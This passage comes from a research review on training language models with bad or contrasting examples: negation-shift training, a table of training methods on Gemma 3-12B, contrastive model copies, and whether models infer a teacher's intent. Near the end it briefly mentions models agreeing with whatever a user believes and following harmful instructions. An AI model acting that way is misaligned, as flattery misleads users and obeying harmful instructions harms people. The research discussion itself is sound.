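Yoon and colleagues propose a method that stays closer to what the model already does. It enlarges the shift that negation causes in the model's scores until another answer wins by a clear margin. This margin is larger if the model was more confident in its original answer. If Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the ordinary question, and negation changes these to 8 and 7, Madrid still wins. Doubling the shift gives 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris, and the model trains towards those scores. A further penalty keeps its answers to ordinary questions from changing.

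The comparison with other training methods used one model, Gemma 3-12B. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer among answers of the same kind.

| Training | Answer changes under negation | New answer is of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 91% |
| Stretched shift | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 54% | 75% |
| DPO | 100% | 43% | 74% |
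| Fine-tuning on alternatives | 97% | 100% | 8% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO got rid of the original answer but often replaced it with the wrong kind of answer, such as something other than a city when the question asked for one. Fine-tuning made the model give nearly the same alternative every time. The stretched shift avoided both problems and raised the rate of changed answers from 47% to 85% on five other sets of questions, but it left the underlying weakness in place. When the original answer was also the alternative the model gave most often, the model changed its answer only 40% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

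Hamdan and Yuret used bad examples differently, training one copy of a model to give correct answers and a second copy to give wrong ones. They then chose the option with the largest difference between the two log-probabilities. Accuracy was 60% without training, 66% with the first copy alone and 81% with both. At one stage, going from 64 wrong examples to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points.

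Like Enkhbayar's model with its labelled code, the second copy learns to reproduce the bad examples. But the researchers then subtract the result, so the model never has to learn that the examples were bad. Plausible wrong answers helped the most, but even irrelevant text from another test raised accuracy to 70%, so some of the gain probably has little to do with learning which plausible answers are wrong. The method is difficult to use for writing text, and Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

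### Whether a model interprets the lesson

Suppose that developers fine-tune two copies of a model on the same account of someone walking on the pavement instead of the grass. They add a note to one version saying that the walker was giving a lesson, and a note to the other saying that the walker was going home. If the model interprets lessons pragmatically, the first copy should become more confident than the second that the grass is forbidden. Its confidence should change if the developers reverse the note's meaning, but not if they only reword it.

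By that standard, the evidence from training is mixed. Tan and colleagues' instructions worked only when they described the relevant behaviour, which suggests the models responded to meaning. Dubiński and colleagues' models reacted to prompts that looked like the training prompt but meant the opposite, which suggests they also learned to respond to surface features. Neither study tested whether a model takes into account what else a teacher could have shown.

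Models seem able to reason about teaching when the prompt describes the whole situation. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models saw a map of connected points with rewards and the path a learner had taken, and could reveal one connection to help the learner find a better path. Most models' choices were closer to those of an ideal Bayesian teacher, which infers from the path what the learner doesn't know, than to simple rules such as pointing to the largest reward. This is evidence about models as teachers, and a model that can infer what a learner is missing doesn't necessarily consider why somebody put an example in its own training data.

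*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) suggests that when language models agree with whatever a user believes, or follow harmful instructions, they are failing to consider the speaker's motives. There are other possible explanations, such as training that rewards agreement.

A larger version of Enkhbayar's experiment would be a more direct test. It could present the same flawed code as correct, as a warning, or as an accident, and put the explanation either in the prompt or in the answer. With 300 outputs per condition instead of about 30, a gap the size of the one he found between plain and labelled code would be just big enough to distinguish from chance.
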